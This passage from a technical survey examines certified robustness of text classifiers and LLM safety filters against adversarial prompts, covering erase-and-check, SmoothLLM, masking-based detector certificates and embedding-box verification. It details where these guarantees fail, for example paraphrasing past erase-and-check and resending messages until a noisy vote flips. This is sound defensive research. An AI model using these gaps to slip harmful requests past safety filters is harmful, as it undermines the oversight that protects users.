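Spam is easy to recognise from a few remaining words. Film reviews are harder, probably because a single "not" can reverse the verdict. When 99% of words are removed, most copies of the short news items have no words left, so the classifier does no better than guessing among the four topics.

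At a deletion rate of 90%, no vote can certify more than 6 edits, and the median spam message already reaches that limit. To raise the limit, the operator would have to increase the deletion rate, because a better classifier would not change it.

Random deletion also helped against attacks that can swap any number of words. TextFooler reduced ordinary RoBERTa to 8% accuracy on film reviews, but the voting version only to 54%. The comparison somewhat favours the voting version, because the researchers counted an attack as a failure if it had not succeeded within ten minutes. Voting slows each query, so the attacker gets fewer tries in that time.

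Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, improved the method by letting the deletion rate depend on the length of the text, because long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still make sense. In their tests, the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by a factor of up to 10³⁰, though nearly all the added texts are nonsense. Each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by several million, because any of about 50,000 words can take any position. If the increase per edit was similar to that in CERT-ED, a factor of 10³⁰ corresponds to only four or five more edits.

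### Whether a paraphrase fits inside the radius

Edit-distance certificates don't restrict which words change, so in principle they can cover a free paraphrase if it is close enough to the original. Turning the eight-word question "How can I quickly open a locked door?" into "The door is locked. What's the fastest way to get it open?" takes 12 edits, because the few words the two versions share come in the opposite order.

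Certifying 12 edits requires p¹² to exceed one half, even when the vote is unanimous, so the operator must delete at least 94.4% of the words. At least 63% of the copies of an eight-word message are then empty. The classifier gives every empty copy the same answer, so these copies decide the vote, and the system would reach the same decision on every eight-word message, harmful or not.

Longer texts have the same problem. Suppose that a paraphrase changes a share ρ of the words in a text of n words, which takes about ρn edits. For a certificate, the average number of words left in each copy has to be less than

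ln 2 / ρ ≈ 0.69 / ρ

The length n cancels out, so whether the text has 20 words or 2,000, the classifier has to decide from an average of fewer than 1.4 words if the paraphrase changes half of them, or at most 7 if it changes a tenth. The same limit applies to AdaptDel for paraphrases of the same length, since it deletes words from both versions at the same rate.

Smoothing over words can therefore certify light editing of texts whose category is obvious from almost any fragment. With this kind of noise, it can't certify thorough paraphrasing, because the noisy copies of the original and of the paraphrase overlap too little. Huang, Marchant and colleagues treat paraphrases of whole sentences as a separate class of attack.

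The certified set is also too broad because any word can replace any other, so it includes texts in which the dangerous part of a request has become harmless. If a flagged request has a certificate of 5 edits, the system also flags every harmless text within 5 edits of it, and a short request may have many such texts.

### Lowering the threshold for a flag

A safety classifier can flag an input even if most of its randomly altered copies pass. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied filters that read an image and a text together, since the two can be harmless separately but hateful in combination (*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*). Their filter flags an input if the share of flagged copies exceeds a threshold τ far below one half, and they certify only "unsafe" decisions.

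For the earlier text with 95% of its votes for "unsafe", setting τ to 5% lets the vote fall by 0.90 before the decision changes, instead of 0.45. At an overlap of 0.9, SAFER's arithmetic then allows 21 changed words instead of 5. For a paraphrase that changes half the words, random deletion could leave up to 6 words on average instead of 1.4.

But the filter also flags any harmless message for which more than 5% of the damaged copies look unsafe. Delattre and colleagues note that a low threshold means flagging messages on weaker evidence. The number of false alarms depends on how the classifier reacts to fragments, which an operator would have to measure on ordinary traffic.

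Delattre and colleagues also show that separate certificates for the text and the image can't be combined, because an adversary who stays within both limits can still change the joint decision. The proof has to treat the two kinds of noise together. Other researchers have applied smoothing to chat models and filters that face adversarial prompts, where the attacker usually adds text instead of rewording it.

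### What the votes cost

These formulas don't depend on the number of parameters in the classifier. A seven-billion-parameter guard model gets the same radius as a small network if their votes are the same, and it may get better votes because it handles damaged text better. This independence from model size is the method's main advantage over deterministic bounds, which became nearly useless after a few layers. *CluCERT* applies randomized smoothing to large language models.

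For synonym swaps, *CluCERT* (2025) makes the random copies faster, removes less informative words, and computes the certified radius on the shortened text. To extend the certificate to the user's original message, one would also have to show that the shortening step treats every rewrite predictably.

Each classifier call takes more compute with a large model. SAFER and CERT-ED used 5,000 calls per text, CISS about 30,000 and Text-CRS 100,100. Zhang and colleagues found that long texts benefit most from extra calls, because there are more ways to alter them.

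CERT-ED's 5,000 calls took between 2.4 and 5.8 seconds per text on one A100 data-centre graphics processor. RoBERTa's base version has about 125 million parameters, and Llama Guard has 56 times as many. If the time grows in proportion to model size, Llama Guard would take two to five minutes per message. It could take longer because a guard model also reads its instructions and list of harm categories on every call, although an operator could store and reuse part of that work. Splitting the calls across many processors could shorten the wait, but the total computation would stay the same.

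Clear-cut messages need far fewer calls. If 100 random copies all get the same answer, then with 99% confidence, that answer's true share among all random copies is at least 95.5%. At an overlap of 0.9, this certifies 5 changed words, compared with 6 for a unanimous vote of 5,000 copies. On the same assumptions as before, 100 calls would take Llama Guard about three to six seconds. Extra calls help more with Gaussian noise. With σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence, CISS gets a radius of 1.5 from a unanimous vote of 100 copies and 3.5 from one of 30,000.

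Saving calls can make live decisions less reliable, however. The certificate guarantees that the right class keeps its lead among all possible copies of a reworded message, but the lead may be tiny. If 51% of all copies of a rewrite are unsafe, a fresh vote of 100 copies has a "safe" majority about 38% of the time. A user could resend the same message until this happens. The operator can reduce the risk by drawing more copies or by blocking a message whenever the vote is close, though blocking adds false alarms.

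The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, so the operator also has to run a vote on every message, including those nobody has reworded. An output filter that checks a response repeatedly as the main model writes it needs a separate vote for each check. With 20 checks and 100 copies per vote, a single answer would take 2,000 classifier calls.

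## Certificates for filters and chat models facing adversarial prompts

Most certificates built for safety systems assume that an attacker leaves a harmful request intact and adds text, often meaningless, to make a filter or chat model mishandle the request. These certificates may give no protection against an attacker who rewords the request.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a procedure that works with any existing safety filter. It creates shortened versions of a message by deleting up to d tokens in every way that could undo an attacker's additions. It then flags the message if the filter flags the original or any shortened version.

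The proof is short. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker appends a suffix of m tokens, where m is at most d. Erase-and-check deletes one token from the end of the message, then two, and so on up to d. After it deletes m tokens, the remaining text is exactly P. The filter flags P, so the procedure flags the whole message.

The same argument works for text added in the middle if erase-and-check tries the matching deletions. It holds for any filter and any added tokens, and it needs no random sampling. If the filter is randomized and flags P with probability p, erase-and-check flags the altered message with probability at least p.

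Certifying a request therefore takes only one run of the filter on it. The certified accuracy on harmful requests equals the filter's ordinary detection rate, whatever the value of d. Kumar and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, a general chat model instructed to act as a filter, detected 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small transformer trained for the task, detected all 120 requests in its test set, so its true detection rate on similar requests is probably at least 97.5%. Without erase-and-check, an automated attack reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero by adding only 12 tokens.

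The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker may add text. In the table, n is the length of the received message in tokens. The example is a 16-token request with 20 added tokens, so n = 36 and d = 20.

| Permitted additions | Filter calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A suffix | d + 1 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | At most about n × d | 531 |
| Separate tokens anywhere | One for each way to delete up to d of n tokens, roughly nᵈ for small d | 55 billion |

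On one A100 processor, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds to check a short harmless prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds to check it for six separate tokens. Kumar and colleagues also tried faster versions that skip some deletions. One version checked a random 30% of the deletions and detected more than 90% of the attacked requests, but it has no guarantee because it may skip the deletion that recovers P.

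Erase-and-check resembles a vote in which one flagged shortened copy is enough to flag the prompt, the extreme case of the previous section's low threshold. Kumar and colleagues proved that a majority vote over the same shortened copies could certify against suffixes of at most d/2 tokens.

### What the deletions do to harmless messages

Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only the decision to flag a harmful request, so an attacker can still add text that gets a harmless message blocked. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to do this. That is reasonable for users, but a chat system may also read web pages or documents whose authors want to disrupt it.

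A bigger problem is that each shortened version adds another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged each version independently with probability 0.1%, erase-and-check would block about 2% of harmless messages when checking 21 versions and 41% when checking 531. The versions overlap heavily, so the filter's errors are not independent and the real increase should be smaller.

In tests with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98%. In tests with blocks inserted anywhere in the message, DistilBERT still passed 98.3% when the procedure deleted up to 30 tokens. Llama 2 became so much slower and less accurate that Kumar and colleagues stopped testing it at 12 tokens. DistilBERT probably did better because its training data included shortened harmless prompts labeled "safe".

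These harmless prompts were easy, however. ChatGPT wrote them, and they ask about topics such as supply and demand or the life of Marie Curie. Ordinary traffic also contains harmless messages that look more harmful with some words missing. "How can I open a locked door? I've lost my key." loses its innocent explanation if the procedure deletes the second sentence. If the procedure may delete individual tokens, "How can I not hurt my dog when I clip its claws?" can lose the word "not". A more accurate filter would not solve this problem, because it might be right to flag the shortened text.

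### When the user rewords the request

The erase-and-check guarantee covers only messages that still contain every token of the original request in the original order. If a user replaces even one word, deleting tokens cannot recover the original request, and the theorem no longer applies. The procedure still flags any reworded request that the filter would flag on its own, but it does not guarantee that the filter will flag the new wording. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

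An operator could extend the guarantee to a few replaced tokens with one more check. Suppose a user replaces r tokens of P. If erase-and-check deletes the r new tokens, what remains is P with r tokens missing. So if the filter flags every version of P with r tokens missing, erase-and-check flags every text made by replacing any r tokens of P. For a 16-token request and r = 2, the operator would need to check 120 versions of P.

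The filter would have to flag the request even without its two most revealing tokens. A filter that sensitive would probably flag many harmless messages too, and a thorough paraphrase changes far more than two tokens.

### A guarantee that depends on the attack

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) protects a chat model's response instead of a filter's decision. The defence makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the chat model answer every copy. A separate judge labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority label.

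Let α be the probability that the answer to one randomly changed copy is harmless. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N answers are harmless, which happens with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, with the sum over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The formula is ordinary probability theory, and the hard part is finding a lower bound for α. *SmoothLLM* gets one by assuming that the added suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails whenever k or more of the suffix's characters change. Then α is at least the probability that k or more of the random changes land in the suffix, which can be calculated by counting.

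The SmoothLLM guarantee is weaker than a certificate over a perturbation set because it covers one attack at a time, and only if that attack is fragile.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two chat models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They built attacks from 500 harmful requests and measured how often these still worked after random changes. The success rate fell quickly as more characters changed, but it levelled off above zero, so the attacks were not strictly k-unstable. The results fitted the curve

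success rate ≈ a·exp(−b·i) + c

where i is the number of changed characters and c is the floor at which the curve levels off.

They therefore replaced the assumption with a probabilistic one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more of its characters have changed. The lower limit becomes

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k changes land in the suffix)

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an operator accepts ε = 0.05. For one type of attack on Llama 2, the fitted values were a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013, and the curve drops below 0.05 at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 at random. At least six of the changed characters are in the suffix about 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest N = 10 copies to reach a success probability of 95%, and the formula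 gives 99.998% with these numbers.

That figure is too optimistic because the 5% success rate is an average over many attack prompts, and the formula needs a separate limit for each prompt. Suppose 95% of the prompts never worked after six changes and the other 5% always did. The average would still be 5%, but voting would not stop the prompts that always worked, so the defence would succeed about 95% of the time. An attacker who used only those prompts would succeed far more often.

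### Fitted guarantees and new attacks

Kumarappan and Mehrotra also tested attacks that rephrase a harmful request to make it look innocent or persuasive, which are the closest to meaning-preserving rewrites. Random changes weakened these attacks much less. Their success rate fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher floor, presumably because a few wrong characters leave the meaning of a sentence intact. If that floor is above the ε an operator accepts, no value of k is large enough for the method to give a guarantee.

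The result also depends on how the defence changes the text. When it replaced one continuous block of characters instead of scattered ones, the fitted floor for Llama 2 was 0.043 and the curve fell more slowly. Keeping the success rate at or below 5% would then require changing 28 characters in the suffix, but the defence in the worked example changes only 24 in the whole prompt.

An operator has to refit the curve for each combination of model, attack and type of random change. No data exists for an attack that nobody has seen, so ε is a guess in that case. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, but a determined attacker would look for prompts that survive random changes.

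The fitted guarantee is therefore best understood as a forecast of how the defence will perform against attacks like those in the sample. It can help an operator choose how many copies to run, but it gives no lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Kumarappan and Mehrotra list an extension to semantic perturbations as future work.

### Certified radii for safety detectors

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derived certificates that need no assumption about the attack. They first showed why testing is not enough. An attack with full knowledge of the defence left four types of fixed defence with at most 2% robustness on three chat models. The same attack left randomised defences with 62% to 88% robustness, but they consider these figures too optimistic because randomness can make damaging prompts harder to find without removing them.

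The certificates protect a safety detector's "harmful" verdict against an attacker who may replace up to d tokens with any others. The detector is a chat model with special instructions. The system makes random copies of a prompt, masking each token with probability β, and flags the prompt if the detector flags at least a share τ of the copies.

Suppose that the detector flags a share p of the original's copies. As with random deletion in CERT-ED, the two prompts produce the same copy whenever the masks hide all d changed tokens, which happens with probability βᵈ. The altered prompt therefore keeps at least p − (1 − βᵈ), and the certificate holds if

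p − (1 − βᵈ) ≥ τ

Since p can't exceed 1, βᵈ must be at least τ, which forces the threshold to be extremely low. Chen and colleagues used τ = 0.000046, so the system flags a prompt if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. Even then, the certificate can cover at most 4 changed tokens with β = 0.1 and 7 with β = 0.25. When they raised τ to 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius fell to zero.

The table gives the average certified radius, in tokens, for 50 AdvBench requests with β = 0.1. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per request and a confidence level of 99%. Random tokens replace the masks in the last column.

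| Detector | Masks | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The same method certified an average of 3.84 characters for GPT-4o, fewer than many words contain, when applied to random character changes like SmoothLLM's.

These radii are small, but there is little room to increase them. For each harmful request, Chen and colleagues estimated the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed to make it harmless. The largest radius within which every text is still harmful is one less than this number, and this radius averaged 2.12. A detector with a much larger radius would have to flag many harmless texts.

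A thorough paraphrase replaces far more than two or three tokens, so any radius large enough to cover it also includes harmless texts. Chen and colleagues conclude that future methods may need a distance measure that better reflects meaning.

When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated limit set by meaning rose to 14.60 tokens, because changing the meaning would require altering every repetition. But with β = 0.25, the certified radius for Llama-3-8B with masks rose only to 6.84, just below the ceiling of 7.

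They also tested a setting designed for added suffixes. The system keeps the first ten tokens fixed, adds padding at the end, and randomises everything after the tenth token. With β = 0.25, the average radius for Llama-3-8B was about 6.5 replaced tokens within the randomised part. With β = 1, the radius was infinite because the detector then receives no information about the original tokens after the tenth. The certificate does not cover rewrites that change any of the first ten tokens.

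Because the threshold is low, clearing a harmless message takes a lot of computation. To be 99% sure that a message falls below the threshold, an operator would have to test about 100,000 copies without a single flag. At the earlier rough estimate of two to five minutes per 5,000 calls, Llama Guard would need 40 to 100 minutes of processor time for one message. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts from a public benchmark, and they caution that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

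Delattre and colleagues used the same threshold for LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that reads an image and a text together. The average certified suffix was 3.26 tokens if only the text could change and 3.07 if the image could change too. For replaced tokens anywhere in the text, the averages were 1.02 and 0.33. They averaged over 100 of the original 400 examples, for each of which at least one method had certified something.

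Adding more noise increased the certified radius but reduced the share of examples that could be certified. When each token in the suffix region had a 10% chance of being random, Delattre and colleagues certified 82% of examples, with an average radius of 2.29 tokens. When every token there was random, they certified 41%, with an average radius of 8 tokens. Computing a full set of certificates for one input took about 500 seconds on an H100, a newer processor than the A100.

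*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) moves closer to measuring meaning by limiting both the number of changed tokens and how far their embeddings move. The method protects a chat model's output against changes within these limits. It randomly selects some tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. To cover suffixes, it pads the prompt with dummy tokens and treats an added suffix as a replacement for the padding, so the total length stays fixed.

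A close synonym uses less of this budget than an unrelated word, so the budget suits rewording better than a plain count of replaced words. But words with nearby vectors can differ in meaning. Word positions are also fixed, so a paraphrase that reorders a sentence counts as many replacements, often by words with distant vectors.

### Larger radii with gaps in the proofs

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger radii, but its proof doesn't support them. Its method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, protects a chat model's decision to refuse a harmful request. The method makes many copies of the prompt, each containing all of the system's own instructions but only a random selection of the user's tokens. A majority vote over the copies decides whether to refuse. Extra training, called noise-augmented alignment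 tuning, teaches the model to recognise harmful requests from fragments.

Suppose that the user's message has n tokens, that each copy shows k of them, and that an attacker replaces r. The probability that a copy hides all the replaced tokens is

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

By the same reasoning as for SAFER, the decision is stable if

winner's share − runner-up's share > 2(1 − ρ)

Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem states that a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ is enough, and their algorithm uses that easier condition to calculate the radii.

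In the main setting, each copy shows 70% of the tokens, so ρ = 0.3 for a single replaced token. The correct condition then requires a lead of more than 1.4. A lead can't exceed 1, so the method can't certify even one replacement.

Meeting the easier condition does not guarantee a stable decision. For example, a chat model might comply with copies of a request that contain one particular token and refuse all others. If the original request doesn't contain that token, its lead is 1. The easier condition requires only 0.4, so the algorithm certifies the request against one replacement. But if a user swaps in the token, 70% of the copies contain it, and the majority vote changes from refusing to complying.

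At this setting, Cheng and colleagues report an average radius of 14.6 tokens in one experiment and a median of 8 in another. Both exceed 7 tokens, the largest radius that even the easier condition allows with their 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence.

Showing the model fewer tokens makes valid certificates possible. If each copy shows 10% of the tokens, the correct condition allows at most 6 replacements, while the reported median is 28. Paraphrasing a full sentence would usually take more than 6. Accuracy also drops sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, the model scored 67.9% when it saw 70% of the tokens and 34.2% when it saw 10%.

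The error in the theorem doesn't affect the attack tests. With 70% of the tokens visible, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. These results still call for some caution because several figures differ between the text and the tables. For example, SmoothLLM's certified accuracy is 4.2% in one place and 62.1% in another.

*CluCERT* comes closer to meaning-preserving rewrites, because it makes its random copies by swapping in synonyms and discards copies whose meaning seems to differ from the rest. It certifies a language model's answers to ordinary tasks, not a safety classifier's decisions. With GPT-3.5 and 1,000 copies per text, the average radius was 1.58 words for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for maths problems.

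The radius in *CluCERT* applies to a shortened version of the message. A language model first ranks the words by importance and keeps a fixed number of them, and the radius counts changes among those words. Suppose the certificate covers up to three changed words and a user swaps one word of the original message. The language model may now rank the other words differently and keep five that it had dropped before. The two shortened texts then differ by more than three words, so the certificate doesn't cover the rewrite.

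The guarantee would extend to the full message only if there were a proof that every permitted rewrite changes at most three words of the shortened text. *CluCERT* contains no such proof, and one would be hard to find because a single new word could alter the whole ranking. A fixed rule, such as deleting every word on a preset list, would be easier to analyse because one swap could then add, remove or replace at most one word in the shortened text. An edit-distance certificate like CERT-ED's could cover that change.

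Even for the shortened text, the proof also wrongly assumes that two texts produce the same copy whenever all the changed words are hidden. *CluCERT* replaces each hidden word with one of its synonyms, and different words usually have different lists of synonyms. SAFER's overlaps account for this difference, but the *CluCERT* proof does not.

The calculation also needs a worst-case limit on how often the answer changes when a replaced word is visible. *CluCERT* instead uses the winning answer's share of the votes on the original text. This assumes that the votes are roughly independent of which words are visible, but an attacker would replace the words the answer depends on. Using the largest possible value, 1, would remove the need for this assumption but give smaller radii. The published radii are estimates of robustness, not valid guarantees.

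## Verifying regions of a classifier's internal representations

A free paraphrase can reorder a sentence and change most of its words, so no synonym table or small limit on edits will cover it. Instead of listing texts, some researchers turn a sentence and some of its paraphrases into vectors, enclose those vectors in a shape, and prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every point inside. The proof then covers any other paraphrase whose vector falls within the shape.

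The proof covers vectors, but an operator needs a guarantee about sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) examine this embedding gap in *NLP Verification*. Nearly all the vectors in a region match no sentence, so a proof can cover infinitely many vectors without covering a single new text. An encoder may also place sentences with different meanings close together, so a region drawn around one meaning can contain sentences with another. Nobody can list the sentences in a region, because the encoder can't be run backwards.

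### From paraphrases to a box

Casadio and colleagues use a sentence encoder, which is a pretrained transformer, to turn a whole text into one vector, and a small classifier to label that vector. They verify only the classifier. In *ANTONIO*, which describes the tool used in these experiments, Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) explain that even BERT, with about 110 million parameters, was far too large for the verification software of the time.

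The encoder has 22 million parameters and produces 384 numbers per sentence. The tool compresses these by keeping the directions in which the data vary most. In the main experiments, the classifier takes 30 numbers as input and has one layer of 128 units followed by 2 outputs, for a total of about 4,200 parameters.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them, and it includes every weighted average of them. Computing it for p points in m dimensions takes time proportional to about p^(m/2), or p¹⁵ for 30 dimensions. Casadio and colleagues instead use boxes, which they call hyper-rectangles. Computing a box requires only the lowest and highest value of each coordinate.

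But a box can have large empty corners. For example, if two paraphrases have the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 1), the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes runs from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second, so it includes the empty corners (1, 1) and (2, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees shrinks the box to the line between the two points. Casadio and colleagues choose the rotation by singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which a set of points spreads out.

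They tested the method on two collections. One has 6,800 questions, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. The other has 2,917 queries, about half of them medical. A filter might need to catch the identity questions because some laws require chatbots to disclose what they are, and the medical ones to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. They verified boxes only for the class that the filter should catch and accepted some false alarms in return, as an operator would with a guarantee that covers only flagged texts.

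### Easy proofs and empty boxes

Casadio and colleagues measure verifiability, the share of regions for which the proof succeeds, and generalisability, the share of newly altered sentences whose vectors fall inside any of the regions. They altered sentences mostly by adding typos and by deleting, repeating or reordering words. For medical queries, they also used rewrites by a program called Polyjuice. The table shows both measures for a normally trained classifier checked with the verifier ERAN, which uses bounds like those of linear relaxation.

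| Regions | Identity: verified | Identity: altered sentences inside | Medical: verified | Medical: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube around each sentence, half-width 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cube around each sentence, half-width 0.05 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| One large box for the whole class | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.0% | 37.1% |
| Box around each sentence and its altered versions | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

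The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain very few sentences, only 10 of the 11,209 altered queries in the medical collection. Making the cubes ten times wider multiplies their volume by 10³⁰, so they contain many more sentences, but nearly all the proofs fail.

Boxes fitted to altered versions of each sentence (word changes for identity questions, Polyjuice rewrites for medical queries) do better than the wider cubes on both measures. The average medical box has about 200 times the volume of one of these cubes, yet ERAN verified ten times as many medical boxes as cubes, so shape evidently matters as well as size.

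The percentages of sentences inside a region include sentences in regions that failed verification. For example, the single large box contains half of the altered identity questions, but none of them are certified because the box failed verification. A collection of regions that contains 48% of sentences may therefore protect very few of them if only a small share of its regions were verified. The new alterations were also of the same general kinds as those used to build the fitted boxes, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many free paraphrases would fall inside.

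### Better training and better verifiers

Some of the failures came from ERAN's loose bounds. A more exact verifier, Marabou, raised the verified share of the fitted boxes from 1.8% to 11.7% for identity questions and from 50.1% to 61.6% for medical queries. It splits each ReLU unit into two cases, negative input and positive input. The network is linear within each combination of cases, so a solver can check each combination exactly. This is feasible with 128 units because most stay in one case throughout a small box.

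Casadio and colleagues got a larger improvement by searching each box for the vector the classifier handled worst and training the classifier on it. This raised the shares Marabou verified to 45.1% and 82.2%, while accuracy on ordinary test sentences fell by only about one percentage point. Adding altered sentences to the training data without searching inside the boxes didn't reliably help, and it lowered the verified share in the medical collection.

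With the same trained medical classifier and boxes, the verified share ranged from 29.1% using the verifier CORA to 88.4% using α,β-CROWN. Replacing CORA's boxes with zonotopes raised its share to 55.7%. A low verified share can therefore be due to the verifier as much as the classifier.

Verifiers have continued to improve, but they can still produce incorrect results. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine linear relaxation with splitting into cases. The competition still includes a benchmark based on Casadio and colleagues' work. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, while three other tools had 58, 94 and 955 such results. A method that is sound in theory can therefore still produce false certificates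 because of software errors. In the long term, the organisers aim to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

### Paraphrases written by a language model

In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues built boxes from typos, word changes and paraphrases by Vicuna, the chat model from the SmoothLLM tests. They also tried discarding altered sentences whose vectors pointed in a very different direction from the original's. With this filter, special training and the small encoder, Marabou verified 21.9% of the boxes for identity questions and 73.5% of those for medical queries.

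The verified boxes contained 21.7% of 44,013 altered identity questions and 70.6% of 15,530 altered medical queries. These percentages are more useful than the earlier ones because they count only verified boxes. But the totals match the number of altered sentences, before filtering, from which the boxes were built, so the test sentences do not appear to be new. A box always contains the points used to draw it, which would explain why the share of sentences inside verified boxes is close to the share of boxes verified. The experiment does not measure how many unseen Vicuna paraphrases the boxes would catch.

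It does test the other side of the embedding gap. Casadio and colleagues define the embedding error as the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. They found 3 such boxes out of 3,400 (0.09%) for identity questions and none out of 989 for medical queries. The count changes with the classifier, so it evidently covers only verified boxes. About 744 of the identity boxes were verified, so the rate among them is about 0.4%.

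This is low, but the test used a limited sample of sentences from the wrong class, about 40,000 altered identity questions and 13,000 altered medical queries. A box that contained none of these could still contain other sentences from the wrong class. The filter is guaranteed to block any harmless request in a verified box for dangerous requests. It is also guaranteed to let through any dangerous request in a verified box for safe requests, which is worse.

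Some errors come from the rewrites themselves. Two people checked 100 of Vicuna's rewrites and judged that between 70% and 88% kept the right label, depending on the person and the collection. One rewrite of a user's question about a missed period described the period as misplaced. When researchers use such a rewrite to define a box, the box extends towards a meaning they didn't intend to include.

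Verification was harder with a larger encoder. With a 2.7-billion-parameter encoder, Marabou verified 11.6% of the identity boxes and 24.9% of the medical ones after special training, compared with at least 15.9% and 70.6% for the small encoder. The larger encoder came from a different model family, so size may not fully explain the difference. The larger encoder's boxes also had much greater volume, but volumes are hard to compare because encoders can scale their vectors differently.

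With the small encoder and no filtering of the paraphrases, training on regions raised the share of altered identity questions that the classifier caught from 71.9% to 94.7%. On unaltered questions, the share of flags that were correct fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. With the largest encoder, that share fell from 96.7% to 60.2%. Training on regions can thus make a filter more consistent across rewordings even when the proofs fail, but it sometimes causes many more false alarms.

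### An exact check for the last layer

In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues applied boxes to three safety classifiers that they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The last of these has eight billion parameters, about the size of a deployed guard model. They made verification easy by covering only the last step, which takes the vector x that the transformer has computed for the whole prompt and produces a harm score:

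z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b
harm score = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The interval rule for a linear layer gives the lowest possible z in a box where each coordinate xᵢ runs from lᵢ to uᵢ. It uses lᵢ where wᵢ is positive and uᵢ where wᵢ is negative:

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The sigmoid increases with z, so the lowest score in the box is sigmoid(z_min). The classifier flags the whole box exactly when this score is above the threshold. This bound is exact because there is only one layer and each coordinate appears once.

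With weights of 2 and −1, a bias of 0, and the box from the earlier example (x₁ between 1 and 2, x₂ between 0 and 1), the score is lowest at the corner (1, 1), where z = 2 − 1 = 1 and the score is 0.73. The box therefore passes at a threshold of 0.7 but fails at 0.8.

The check is just as exact after rotation, because rotating the weights along with the points gives the same scores. But rotation changes which vectors the box includes. The two points that defined this box, (1, 0) and (2, 1), score 0.88 and 0.95. The rotated box contains only the line segment between them, so its lowest score is 0.88 and it also passes at 0.8.

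Kezins and colleagues used 10,000 harmful prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people. They first drew one box around all the prompts, then a separate box around each cluster of similar vectors. Casadio and colleagues' boxes each enclose paraphrases of one prompt, but these enclose many different prompts. They therefore test whether a classifier catches a whole category of harm, which is a much stronger requirement than stability under rewording.

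Every configuration failed for all three classifiers. For the versions with several boxes, this means at least one box failed. The table compares the results with ordinary tests on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The cautious threshold is low enough to catch all 100 harmful prompts.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy (AUC) | 0.9560 | 0.8229 | 0.9937 |
| Balanced threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
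| Harmful prompts flagged at it | 86 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful prompts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| All boxes passed | No | No | No |
| Mixture coverage, balanced threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Mixture coverage, cautious threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

### Boxes that had to fail

Each classifier missed some of the prompts that Kezins and colleagues used to draw the boxes. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gave one of them a score of 0.003, far below its threshold of 0.80. The lowest score in any box containing that prompt's vector is therefore at most 0.003. The three single boxes had to fail, and running the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts would have been enough to predict this. The clustering method can leave unusual points out of every cluster, so the missed prompts did not guarantee the failures with several boxes.

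Kezins and colleagues cite the low scores as evidence that the failures are real and don't just come from drawing the boxes too large. They are right that the classifiers miss harmful prompts. But the scores show this without any boxes, so the result doesn't support their broader argument that verification finds problems that testing misses.

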